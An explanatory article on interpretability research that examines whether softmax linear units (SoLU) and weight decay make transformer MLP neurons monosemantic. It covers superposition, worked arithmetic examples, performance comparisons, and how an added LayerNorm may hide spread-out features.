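# SoLU activations and weight decay in transformer MLP layers, and whether they make neurons interpretable

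## Why neurons in transformer MLP layers are hard to read

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. In language models, much of the difficulty lies in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, whose units, called neurons, often have no single recognisable meaning. Two design choices might help. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that Anthropic published in 2022, makes the neurons in a layer compete with one another. Weight decay, a standard training technique, pulls a network's weights steadily towards zero.

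A design choice may be said to help interpretability if it leaves fewer neurons active at a time, if it makes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly look coherent to a human reader, or if it makes each neuron represent only one property of the input. Interpretability researchers most want the third, and neither of the first two guarantees it.

### What an MLP layer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each block of the transformer first runs an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard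 formula, which splits into two steps:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is the activation function. In the simplest case, σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer then adds y to the residual stream.

The neurons are the coordinates of h. A neuron's value before σ is its pre-activation, and its value after σ is its activation. One row of W₁ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and one column of W₂ determines what the neuron contributes when it is active. Many recent models use a gated variant, which multiplies h, coordinate by coordinate, by a second linear function of x. A neuron is still one coordinate of the vector that enters W₂. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much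 Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

The weights describe the network completely, but understanding them requires knowing what the neurons mean. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced SoLU, explains this by comparing the weights to compiled code and the activations to the program's variables. A reader can't follow the code without knowing what the variables hold.

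### Features, and why the neuron axes are special

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is base64" (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so a vector holding two features at strengths a and b is a times the first direction plus b times the second. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that works in some settings, with known exceptions.

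Nothing in a transformer's architecture favours any particular set of directions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which the residual stream vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix M, and the weights applied to them are multiplied by M⁻¹. The coordinates change, but the output stays the same. The individual coordinates therefore carry no special meaning, and such a space has a non-privileged basis.

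Inside the MLP layer, rotating a vector before the activation function and rotating it back afterwards can change the result. ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts only along the neuron axes, so the hidden vector h has a privileged basis.

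This makes it useful for a feature to lie along a neuron. If a feature has its own neuron, the activation function acts on that feature alone rather than on a mixture, and the neuron's bias can serve as the feature's threshold. This creates pressure during training to align features with neurons, though other pressures may outweigh it.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a difference between the two kinds of space by studying how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between singular and plural verbs ("The parent is", "The parents are"). They searched for the smallest set of units that preserved this choice while all other units stayed at their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were coordinates of h than when they were coordinates of y, the output of the same layer.

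### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. The best-documented examples are neurons in image classifiers that respond to curved edges. Cammarata and colleagues used seven separate lines of evidence, across two papers, to confirm that these neurons detect curves.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The simpler explanation is that these are separate features, though they may have some undiscovered connection. A researcher who sees only that the neuron is active cannot tell which of them is present.

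Language models also have some neurons that are easier to read. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B fifty questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron that an automatic labelling tool had linked to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is good evidence about the neuron's role in questions about capitals, but it doesn't show that the neuron is inactive on everything else, as a monosemantic neuron would be.

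### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. When two features' directions overlap, each causes an error in reading the other, called interference.

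Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to inspect completely. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Give feature A the direction (1, 0), feature B (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C (−0.5, −0.87). To store a combination, add up the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and apply ReLU. If every feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the arithmetic comes out like this:

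| Features present | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, and ReLU removes them. A feature that appears alone is therefore recovered exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. When two features appear together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three appear together, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none are present.

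The triangle's advantage depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could instead give A and B an axis each, drop C, and always output C's average value, for an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. At p = 0.5, dropping C is better, with an error of 0.25 against 0.56. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 0.01 the triangle's is about 65 times smaller. Features in a real network are neither equally important nor independent, so these figures only illustrate why rare features favour superposition.

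The trained toy models behaved the same way. Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on common features kept only the two most important. Networks trained on rare features kept more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. Linear networks never did this. Elhage and colleagues then put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gave it true neurons, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. As the features became rarer, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds.

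The usual quick test of a neuron is to collect its top dataset examples, the passages on which it activates most strongly, and look for a common theme. In another toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many neurons ended up with a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for several secondary features. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the primary feature and the weaker ones from a mixture, so it would pass the quick test despite being polysemantic.

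None of this proves that superposition is the cause in large language models, where nobody has an independent list of the features. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. They also cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The literature uses "sparse" for three things. Features are sparse in the data when each one is rarely present. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the word this way. It writes S for the probability that a feature is zero, so p in the example above is 1 − S. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons is substantially active on a given token. Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero.

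Rare features and sparse activations are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to mistakes. Rare features push a network towards polysemantic neurons, while researchers have hoped that sparse activations would make neurons less polysemantic. Features can also be rare without activations being sparse. Imagine 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, each present on 0.5% of tokens, so that a typical token has about 50 features. If each feature involves 20 neurons chosen at random, around 64% of the neurons are active on a typical token. If each feature involves just one neuron, the figure falls to around 5%. Activations are then very sparse, but the average neuron still represents ten features.

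### Weight decay

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step an algorithm called the optimiser computes the gradient, the direction of change that would raise the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Weight decay adds a small shrinkage to every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

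θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η∇f(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇f for the gradient of the loss, η for the learning rate (the step size) and λ for the rate of decay. If the loss gives no reason to maintain a weight, that weight decays exponentially.

An L2 penalty instead adds (λ′/2)‖θ‖², a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, to the loss, which adds λ′θ to the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the two methods take identical steps when λ′ = λ/η. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this equivalence fails as soon as the optimiser uses momentum, a running average of past gradients.

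With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the difference has a clear direction. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. An L2 penalty is part of the gradient, so its pull towards zero goes through the same division. If one weight usually has gradients 100 times larger than another's, the penalty pulls on it roughly 100 times less, relative to its size. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of λ′ makes the two methods equivalent for optimisers of this type. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division, which is why they call it "decoupled":

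θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradients, v̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay now shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for training large language models. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step.

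Comparisons between experiments therefore need some care, because software libraries have often labelled an L2 penalty "weight decay". The λ in the AdamW equation is also multiplied by the learning rate, while the λ in the first equation is not, so equal values do not mean equal strength. Weight decay shrinks weights repeatedly but never to exactly zero, so it does not produce weight sparsity in the strict sense. It may indirectly make neurons activate rarely, by shrinking their input weights.

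### Can training choices make neurons monosemantic, and at what price?

SoLU and weight decay both act during training, so using them for interpretability depends on whether one can train a model with less superposition. This is easy in toy models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) reports that penalizing the total size of the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss.

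The researchers expected that removing superposition would be hard in a real language model, because so many features of language are extremely rare. For example, language models know about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A model with a separate neuron for every such feature would need to be much larger, or it would have to leave out most of them. The paper also gives a reason to expect that superposition can be reduced slightly with little harm to performance, because training should settle at a level where a slight change in either direction barely affects the loss. Experiments are needed to find how far superposition can be reduced before performance noticeably worsens.

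The main alternative leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-express the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used one to break a layer of 512 neurons down into 4,096 features. Neurons remain relevant, however. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons reproduced Llama's behaviour on the verb task almost perfectly, and this set was about as small as those they could build from SAE features. But a small set of neurons can still be hard to read. When the same researchers traced the question about Dallas, their method returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions.

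## How SoLU makes neurons compete

Elhage and colleagues developed SoLU by asking which properties of an MLP layer might make its neurons less polysemantic. They listed five: activation sparsity, lateral inhibition, weight sparsity, superlinear activation functions, and more neurons per parameter or per unit of computation. *Softmax Linear Units (SoLU)*, a set of Chinese reading notes on their paper, explains the reasoning behind each.

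### Five properties that might reduce polysemanticity

The argument for activation sparsity is that limiting the number of active neurons makes superposition harder. A polysemantic neuron's activation is ambiguous, so other neurons have to be active to determine which feature is present. A layer in superposition may therefore need more active neurons than there are features present.

In lateral inhibition, activity in one neuron reduces activity in others. Xie, Hahnloser and Seung (2000), in *Learning Winner-take-all Competition Between Groups of Neurons in Lateral Inhibitory Networks*, describe its best-known effect, a winner-take-all competition that ends with a single active neuron. They also show how to arrange the inhibition so that groups of neurons compete and a whole group can win. A designer must also avoid having all the neurons suppress one another so that only small activations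 remain.

With a superlinear function such as squaring, doubling the input more than doubles the output. If a feature produces a pre-activation of x on one neuron and zero elsewhere, squaring gives an output vector of length x². If the same feature is spread evenly over N neurons, with the length of the pre-activation vector unchanged, each neuron gets x/√N, which squares to x²/N, and the output vector has length x²/√N. With four neurons, the feature comes out half as strong as it does with one, and the model would need larger activations or larger output weights to make up the difference. *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a hackathon paper, says that such a function may encourage a model to align its features with neurons.

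Squaring also penalises sharing a neuron between two features that are active at the same time. If they contribute a and b, the output is a² + b² + 2ab, and the extra 2ab is interference.

SoLU doesn't address the remaining two properties. Weight sparsity might help because a relationship between two features needs only one weight if each feature has its own neuron, but many small weights if the features are spread across neurons. But this reasoning requires a privileged basis at both ends of the weight matrix, and the residual stream doesn't have one.

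If polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, adding more would help. Enlarging the model may not work, because a more capable model may also represent more features, so the aim is to add neurons without adding much computation. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) does this by replacing each MLP layer with a very large pool of neurons, from which a selection network picks a handful for each token. The computation needed to choose them grows only with the square root of the pool's size. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of these layers' parameters.

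### From GeLU to SoLU

The baseline models in the SoLU study used GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(z) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1)

GeLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a gate that is nearly 1 for large positive values and nearly 0 for large negative ones. The gate depends only on that neuron's pre-activation. The sigmoid can be written as eᶻ/(eᶻ + e⁰), so one can think of it as comparing its input z with a fixed value of zero.

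Softmax replaces the fixed rival with all the other neurons in the layer. It gives neuron i the share

sᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over every neuron, including i. Elhage and colleagues put this share in place of the sigmoid:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · sᵢ

The neurons compete because their shares are all positive and add up to 1, so one neuron's share can grow only if others shrink. In a layer of two neurons with inputs x and 0, the first neuron's share is sigmoid(x). Its SoLU output is therefore x · sigmoid(x), which differs from the GeLU approximation, x · sigmoid(1.7x), only by lacking the factor of 1.7.

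The paper illustrates SoLU by applying it to three small vectors and rounding the results. The table gives these results to two decimal places, adds a fourth vector, and shows the GeLU approximation for comparison.

| Pre-activations | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.85 each | 0.25 each |
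| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 1.94 each | 0.50 each |

In the first row, the larger pre-activations are 4 times the smaller ones. After GeLU the ratio is about 5, and after SoLU it is about 80. In general, SoLU multiplies the ratio of two neurons' pre-activations by e raised to their difference. SoLU makes activations only approximately sparse, because its output is exactly zero only when the pre-activation is zero.

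The other rows show the effect of spreading a feature out. The paper compares (4, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 1, 1, 1), but the second vector is half as long, so part of the difference in output comes from the shorter input. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns it into a vector of length 1, while the output for (4, 0, 0, 0) has length 3.79. With GeLU the two lengths are 3.87 and 4.00, so spreading the feature out barely shortens the output.

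SoLU makes a feature spread evenly over k neurons k times weaker than a feature of the same length on a single neuron, provided the other neurons' shares are negligible. For example, a feature on two neurons loses half its strength. A group of neurons can still dominate the layer together.

### Inhibition in the derivatives

The derivatives show how a small change in one pre-activation affects each output. Write yᵢ for neuron i's output, xᵢsᵢ. Then

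∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = sᵢ + xᵢsᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −xᵢsᵢsⱼ  (for j ≠ i)

With ReLU or GeLU, the derivative of yᵢ with respect to xⱼ is always zero when i and j are different neurons, because no neuron's pre-activation affects another neuron's output. With SoLU, this derivative describes how neuron j inhibits neuron i. It has the opposite sign to xᵢ, while yᵢ has the same sign as xᵢ, so raising xⱼ moves yᵢ towards zero whether yᵢ is positive or negative. For example, in a layer with pre-activations (−1, 0), the first neuron's output is −0.27. Raising the second pre-activation to 1 changes that output to −0.12.

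Because of the factor sⱼ, neurons with large shares do most of the inhibiting. In the earlier example, (4, 1, 4, 1), raising the first pre-activation by 0.1 raises the first neuron's output by about 0.15 and lowers the third neuron's by about 0.09. Raising the second pre-activation by 0.1 lowers the first neuron's output by less than 0.005.

These derivatives also affect training. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), a paper on softmax in attention layers, points out that softmax gradients approach zero when the inputs are very far apart, which slows learning. SoLU avoids part of this problem because it multiplies the share by x. When a neuron has nearly all of the share, its derivative with respect to its own pre-activation is close to 1, so training can still adjust it. A neuron with a tiny share usually has a derivative near zero, so each neuron probably learns mainly from tokens on which its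 share is substantial.

### Competition in a wide layer

Four neurons make for easy arithmetic, but real MLP layers have thousands, and this changes the result considerably. Rearranging the formula for the share gives

sᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢ − Tᵢ), where Tᵢ = ln Σⱼ≠ᵢ e^(xⱼ)

A SoLU neuron thus has a gate much like GeLU's, except that the other neurons set its threshold T. At the threshold, the neuron keeps half its value. If all the other neurons in a layer of n are at zero, the threshold is ln(n − 1), so it is higher in wider layers.

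| Neurons in the layer | Share of its value that a pre-activation of 4 keeps | Pre-activation that keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.8% | 1.1 |
| 384 | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| 3,072 | 1.7% | 8.0 |
| 49,152 | 0.1% | 10.8 |

In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs only 0.07 when all the others have pre-activations of 0. Each of the other 3,071 neurons adds e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator, and their total is much larger than the 55 from e⁴. The paper's example, in which a lone 4 passes through nearly unchanged, therefore depends on the layer being narrow.

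The model can compensate for this during training by learning larger pre-activations or pushing those of inactive neurons below zero. If the other 3,071 neurons sit at −4 instead of 0, a pre-activation of 4 keeps 49% of its value. Width does not change the ratio between two neurons' outputs, so a neuron at 4 still has about 80 times the output of a neuron at 1. The study's main models followed SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector and makes its overall size less important.

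In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues applied the softmax separately within blocks of neurons, so neurons in different blocks don't inhibit each other. They did this because each MLP layer was split across several processors, and a softmax over the whole layer would have required extra communication between them. If a layer of 3,072 neurons had eight blocks of 384, for example, the threshold when the other neurons are at zero would fall from 8.0 to 5.9, and one neuron in each block could keep nearly its full value. The researchers saw no substantial effect on performance or interpretability in experiments they describe as informal.

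### ReLU and top-k

ReLU also produces sparse activations, and its zeros are exact. But it applies to each neuron separately and doesn't change positive values, so it leaves both (4, 1, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2) as they are.

A top-k activation keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, it turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into (4, 0, 4, 0). The neurons compete for the k places, and the designer decides exactly how many can be active, which SoLU doesn't allow. However, top-k doesn't penalise spreading a feature over up to k neurons. With k = 8, a feature spread over eight neurons can pass through at full strength, while SoLU would make it about eight times weaker than a feature on one neuron.

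Top-k competition is also abrupt. With k = 1, the pre-activations (4, 3.9) become (4, 0), and a slight change that reverses their order would switch the first neuron off and the second on. SoLU outputs (2.10, 1.85), and these values change smoothly as the order reverses.

Schug's layers use a version of top-k in which a separate network scores the neurons. The layer keeps the eight highest scores in each of several parallel channels and multiplies the chosen neurons' outputs by those scores. The neurons themselves have no activation function. Adding ReLU, GeLU or Swish (a similar function) to models with 1.2 billion parameters raised their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. In that design, competition for the top eight places supplied all the nonlinearity the layer needed. SoLU's nonlinearity also comes entirely from competition, because if each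 neuron's share were fixed, SoLU would only multiply each pre-activation by a constant.

### An incentive to concentrate features

SoLU encourages the model to concentrate each feature on one neuron or a few instead of spreading it over many. Any nonlinear activation function creates pressure to align features with neurons, and SoLU strengthens that pressure. The model can still spread features if doing so lowers the loss enough.

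Concentrating a feature on one neuron also doesn't stop other features from using that neuron. *Softmax Linear Units (SoLU)* raises this doubt about its own examples, which show SoLU suppressing a spread-out feature but not features that overlap. Suppose that features A and B each produce the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU passes both at nearly full strength, so the first neuron is polysemantic even though the activations are as sparse as they could be.

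SoLU distorts the result when A and B occur together. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with the others at zero, each feature alone gives an output of 0.07, while a combined pre-activation of 8 gives 3.94, about 28 times the sum of the separate outputs. But rare features seldom coincide, so the average distortion is likely to be small.

The model still has to distinguish A from B, and SoLU makes this somewhat harder by suppressing a second neuron that helps to tell them apart. If A produces (4, 1, 0, 0) and B produces (4, 0, 1, 0), SoLU reduces the distinguishing value from 1 to about 0.05. A large output weight could restore this weakened signal.

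Toy models do little to show how strong the incentive is. In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) trained small networks to compress ten features into five dimensions and reconstruct them, comparing six activation functions. The SoLU networks had superposition however rare or common the features were. But SoLU acted on the reconstructed output, and the five hidden dimensions had no activation function, so nothing encouraged features to align with those dimensions. The task was also a poor fit for SoLU, as Lad and Kostolansky note, because it required reproducing independent values, while SoLU favours one large value over the rest.

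How much SoLU can achieve also depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if the features lie at right angles to one another but not along the neuron axes. SoLU's incentive suits that case well, because there are no more features than neurons, so the model could give each feature its own neuron, where it would come through more strongly. A model with more features than neurons can't do this and has to drop some features or let them share neurons.

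## What SoLU costs, and what the added LayerNorm hides

If a model has more features than neurons, an activation function that stops features from sharing neurons should make the model worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments, where models with SoLU in place of GeLU performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was worse for larger models. A SoLU model would therefore have to be about 1.4 to 2 times as large as an ordinary model to match it. They doubted that companies would accept the added expense, because training the largest models already costs millions of dollars.

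"Softmax Linear Units" reports that adding a LayerNorm between SoLU and the output matrix removed the performance penalty, and most of its experiments use this version. But the researchers came to believe that the LayerNorm works partly by bringing back features spread over many neurons, which SoLU suppresses.

### Performance with the LayerNorm

The main comparison covers models from about 10 million parameters to about 50 billion. At each size, Elhage and colleagues trained one model with GeLU and one with SoLU and the LayerNorm, keeping the other settings the same. They converted the difference in loss into a difference in model size. Suppose GeLU models reach a loss of 2.3 with 1 billion parameters and 2.1 with 2 billion. A SoLU model that reaches 2.1 with 1 billion parameters would count as 2×, because it matches a GeLU model twice its size.

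All the SoLU models came out between 0.95× and 1.05×, with the largest at 1.01×. In most cases the losses differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. A difference of 0.01 nats corresponds to a difference of about 1% in the probability a model gives to the correct next token. SoLU seemed to do slightly better at larger sizes, but the researchers thought the differences were probably noise.

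"Softmax Linear Units" also reports seven tests of specific abilities. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic, and ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Results on most of the other tests were similar, with no overall trend. A weakness at trivia would fit the idea that SoLU leaves less room for rare features such as obscure facts, but one test out of seven is weak evidence.

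The researchers did not tune the learning rate or other training settings for SoLU. They reused settings from earlier work on ordinary models, so they expected the comparison to understate SoLU's performance, if anything.

SoLU slowed training by less than 1%, because a softmax needs very little computation compared with the large matrix multiplications. The extra LayerNorm can slow training more. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, put a LayerNorm in the same position in GeLU models, along with other changes. They found that the LayerNorms in the MLP layers slowed each training step by 2% in their largest model and 6% in their smallest.

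Their results also show that this LayerNorm improves ordinary models, which the SoLU comparison does not control for. In a model with 125 million parameters, removing it raised perplexity from 15.88 to 16.14, or about 0.016 nats of loss. That is larger than most of the differences between the SoLU and GeLU models. SoLU itself may therefore still raise the loss slightly, with the LayerNorm's general benefit masking the increase. A GeLU model with the same LayerNorm would be a fairer baseline. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer one for their tests of how readable the neurons are, but did not publish its loss.

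### Why the softmax denominator drops out

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain γ and offset β to each coordinate:

LN(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · (hᵢ − m) / √(v + ε) + βᵢ

Here m is the mean of the coordinates of h, v is their variance, and ε is again a tiny constant. If ε is negligible, multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the result, because the mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor, which cancels.

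SoLU's softmax divides every neuron's value by the same positive number. Write uᵢ for xᵢe^(xᵢ) and Z for the softmax denominator, Σⱼ e^(xⱼ), so that SoLU(x)ᵢ = uᵢ/Z. If u has mean m and standard deviation s, then u/Z has mean m/Z and standard deviation s/Z. Before the gains and offsets, LayerNorm gives

(uᵢ/Z − m/Z) / (s/Z) = (uᵢ − m) / s

The denominator Z has dropped out, which gives the identity that Elhage and colleagues state:

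LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The function x · eˣ acts on each neuron separately, as GeLU does. The softmax's normalization therefore has no effect on what the model computes, although it changes the activations that researchers see before the LayerNorm. The superlinear growth of x · eˣ does affect the computation. One very large value still suppresses the others, but it does so through the LayerNorm, which fixes the overall length of the vector.

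In principle, one could train a model with x · eˣ and switch to SoLU afterwards, which would avoid the small amount of extra computation the softmax needs. The researchers mention this option but set aside the numerical problems it might cause. For example, the largest value in one common 16-bit number format is 65,504, and x · eˣ exceeds that once x reaches about 9.

In the larger models, the LayerNorm uses the same blocks of neurons as the softmax, so each block's softmax denominator cancels within that block. The LayerNorm also rescales each block separately, so a strong neuron in one block does not suppress weak activations in another.

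### How LayerNorm restores a spread-out pattern

The table shows what this means for a feature that SoLU suppresses, using a layer of four neurons. It compares a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), with a weaker pattern spread over all four, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The last row adds the two. The LayerNorm here has no gains or offsets, and ε is zero.

| Pre-activations | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
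|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (0.18, −0.07, 0.18, −0.07) | 0.28 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| (4.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (4.36, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00) | 4.36 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

The pre-activation vector in the first row is 4 times as long as the one in the second. After SoLU the ratio is almost 14, so the spread-out pattern looks heavily suppressed. LayerNorm then brings both vectors to the same length, so the output matrix receives the spread-out pattern at full strength.

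LayerNorm gives every vector of n coordinates the length √n, except when all the coordinates are equal. Subtracting the mean turns a vector such as (2, 2, 2, 2) into zero, but LayerNorm amplifies even slight differences between coordinates.

The spread-out pattern almost disappears when it occurs together with the strong neuron. On its own, the pattern produces a difference of 2 between the third neuron and the second. In the last row, where both are present, the difference is only about 0.006, roughly 300 times smaller.

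In a layer of 3,072 neurons, the common length is about 55. A neuron that is active alone has a value of about 55, while a pattern spread evenly over the whole layer gives each neuron a value near 1 or −1. The output matrix adds up all 3,072 contributions, so together they can affect the residual stream as much as the single neuron does, even though each value looks unimportant.

The constant ε in LayerNorm can limit this effect when SoLU's outputs are extremely small. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, if one of the 3,072 neurons has a pre-activation of 4 and the rest are at 0, LayerNorm's output has only 37% of the length it would have without ε. If the pre-activation vector has the same length but its entries are equal in size and alternate in sign, that figure falls below 1%, so most of the suppression survives. Training can remove this limit by making SoLU's outputs larger.

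### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with neurons and dominate the layer whenever they are present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

If this is right, the lower-tier features would be easy to miss, because they are very small before the LayerNorm, where Elhage and colleagues read the neurons' activations. They warn that someone who looked only at these activations might wrongly believe they had understood all the features in the layer. They also suspect that the hidden features are harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model.

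To look for such features, the researchers collected examples that activated a neuron to different degrees, not just those that activated it most. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it, especially when the neuron was only slightly active.

LayerNorm scales each token's vector by a different amount, so it can change which examples appear at a given level of activation. In the table above, the first neuron has a value of 3.79 in the first row and 0.18 in the second before the LayerNorm. Afterwards the values are 1.73 and 1, so the very weak activation in the second row now looks moderate.

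One of the researchers then examined one neuron more systematically. It responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fit this description. Among the weaker activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, so his expectations could have influenced the sorting. The researchers acknowledge this, but they believed the difference was real because it was so striking.

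Even if the count is accurate, it covers only one neuron and does not show that the unrelated activations matter to the model. LayerNorm amplifies all activations on tokens where the layer's activity is low, and some of them could be noise. A stronger test would remove these weak activations after the LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

Barez and colleagues list this "smuggling" of features through the LayerNorm as SoLU's main limitation. They describe it more confidently than Elhage and colleagues, who presented it as a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues think it suggests that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, and they see this as a reason to try constraining the whole network, for example with weight sparsity.

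Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand features they had not been able to find before. If a lower tier of features is hidden, they could conclude less about the rest of the layer from the features they found.

### Superposition or easier training?

Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition in language models explains why performance fell with SoLU, which discouraged features from sharing neurons, and recovered with the added LayerNorm, which made sharing possible again. They call this the first real evidence for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons, but describe it as circumstantial.

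The researchers originally added the LayerNorm for a different reason, which could also explain why it helps. SoLU can make a layer's outputs very small, which may make the model harder to train. LayerNorm would fix this by restoring the outputs to a useful size, whether or not they contain features in superposition.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, found a similar loss and recovery, and attributed both to the size of the outputs. They replaced ReLU with a plain softmax in the MLP layers of a small German-to-English translation model. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its output matches human translations, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. When they added a LayerNorm to the output of each MLP layer, the score returned to 34.21.

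They also compared the variance of the MLP layer's output with that of the residual stream. The ratio was 0.27 with ReLU but only 0.01 with softmax, so the MLP layers were adding very little to the residual stream. With the LayerNorm, the ratio rose to 0.34.

Shen and colleagues also found signs of a learning problem. In the softmax layers, the most active 0.2% of neurons held more than 85% of the total activation. The researchers think most of the other neurons therefore received too little gradient to learn well. The output weights of different neurons also became similar, and adding the LayerNorm reduced this similarity.

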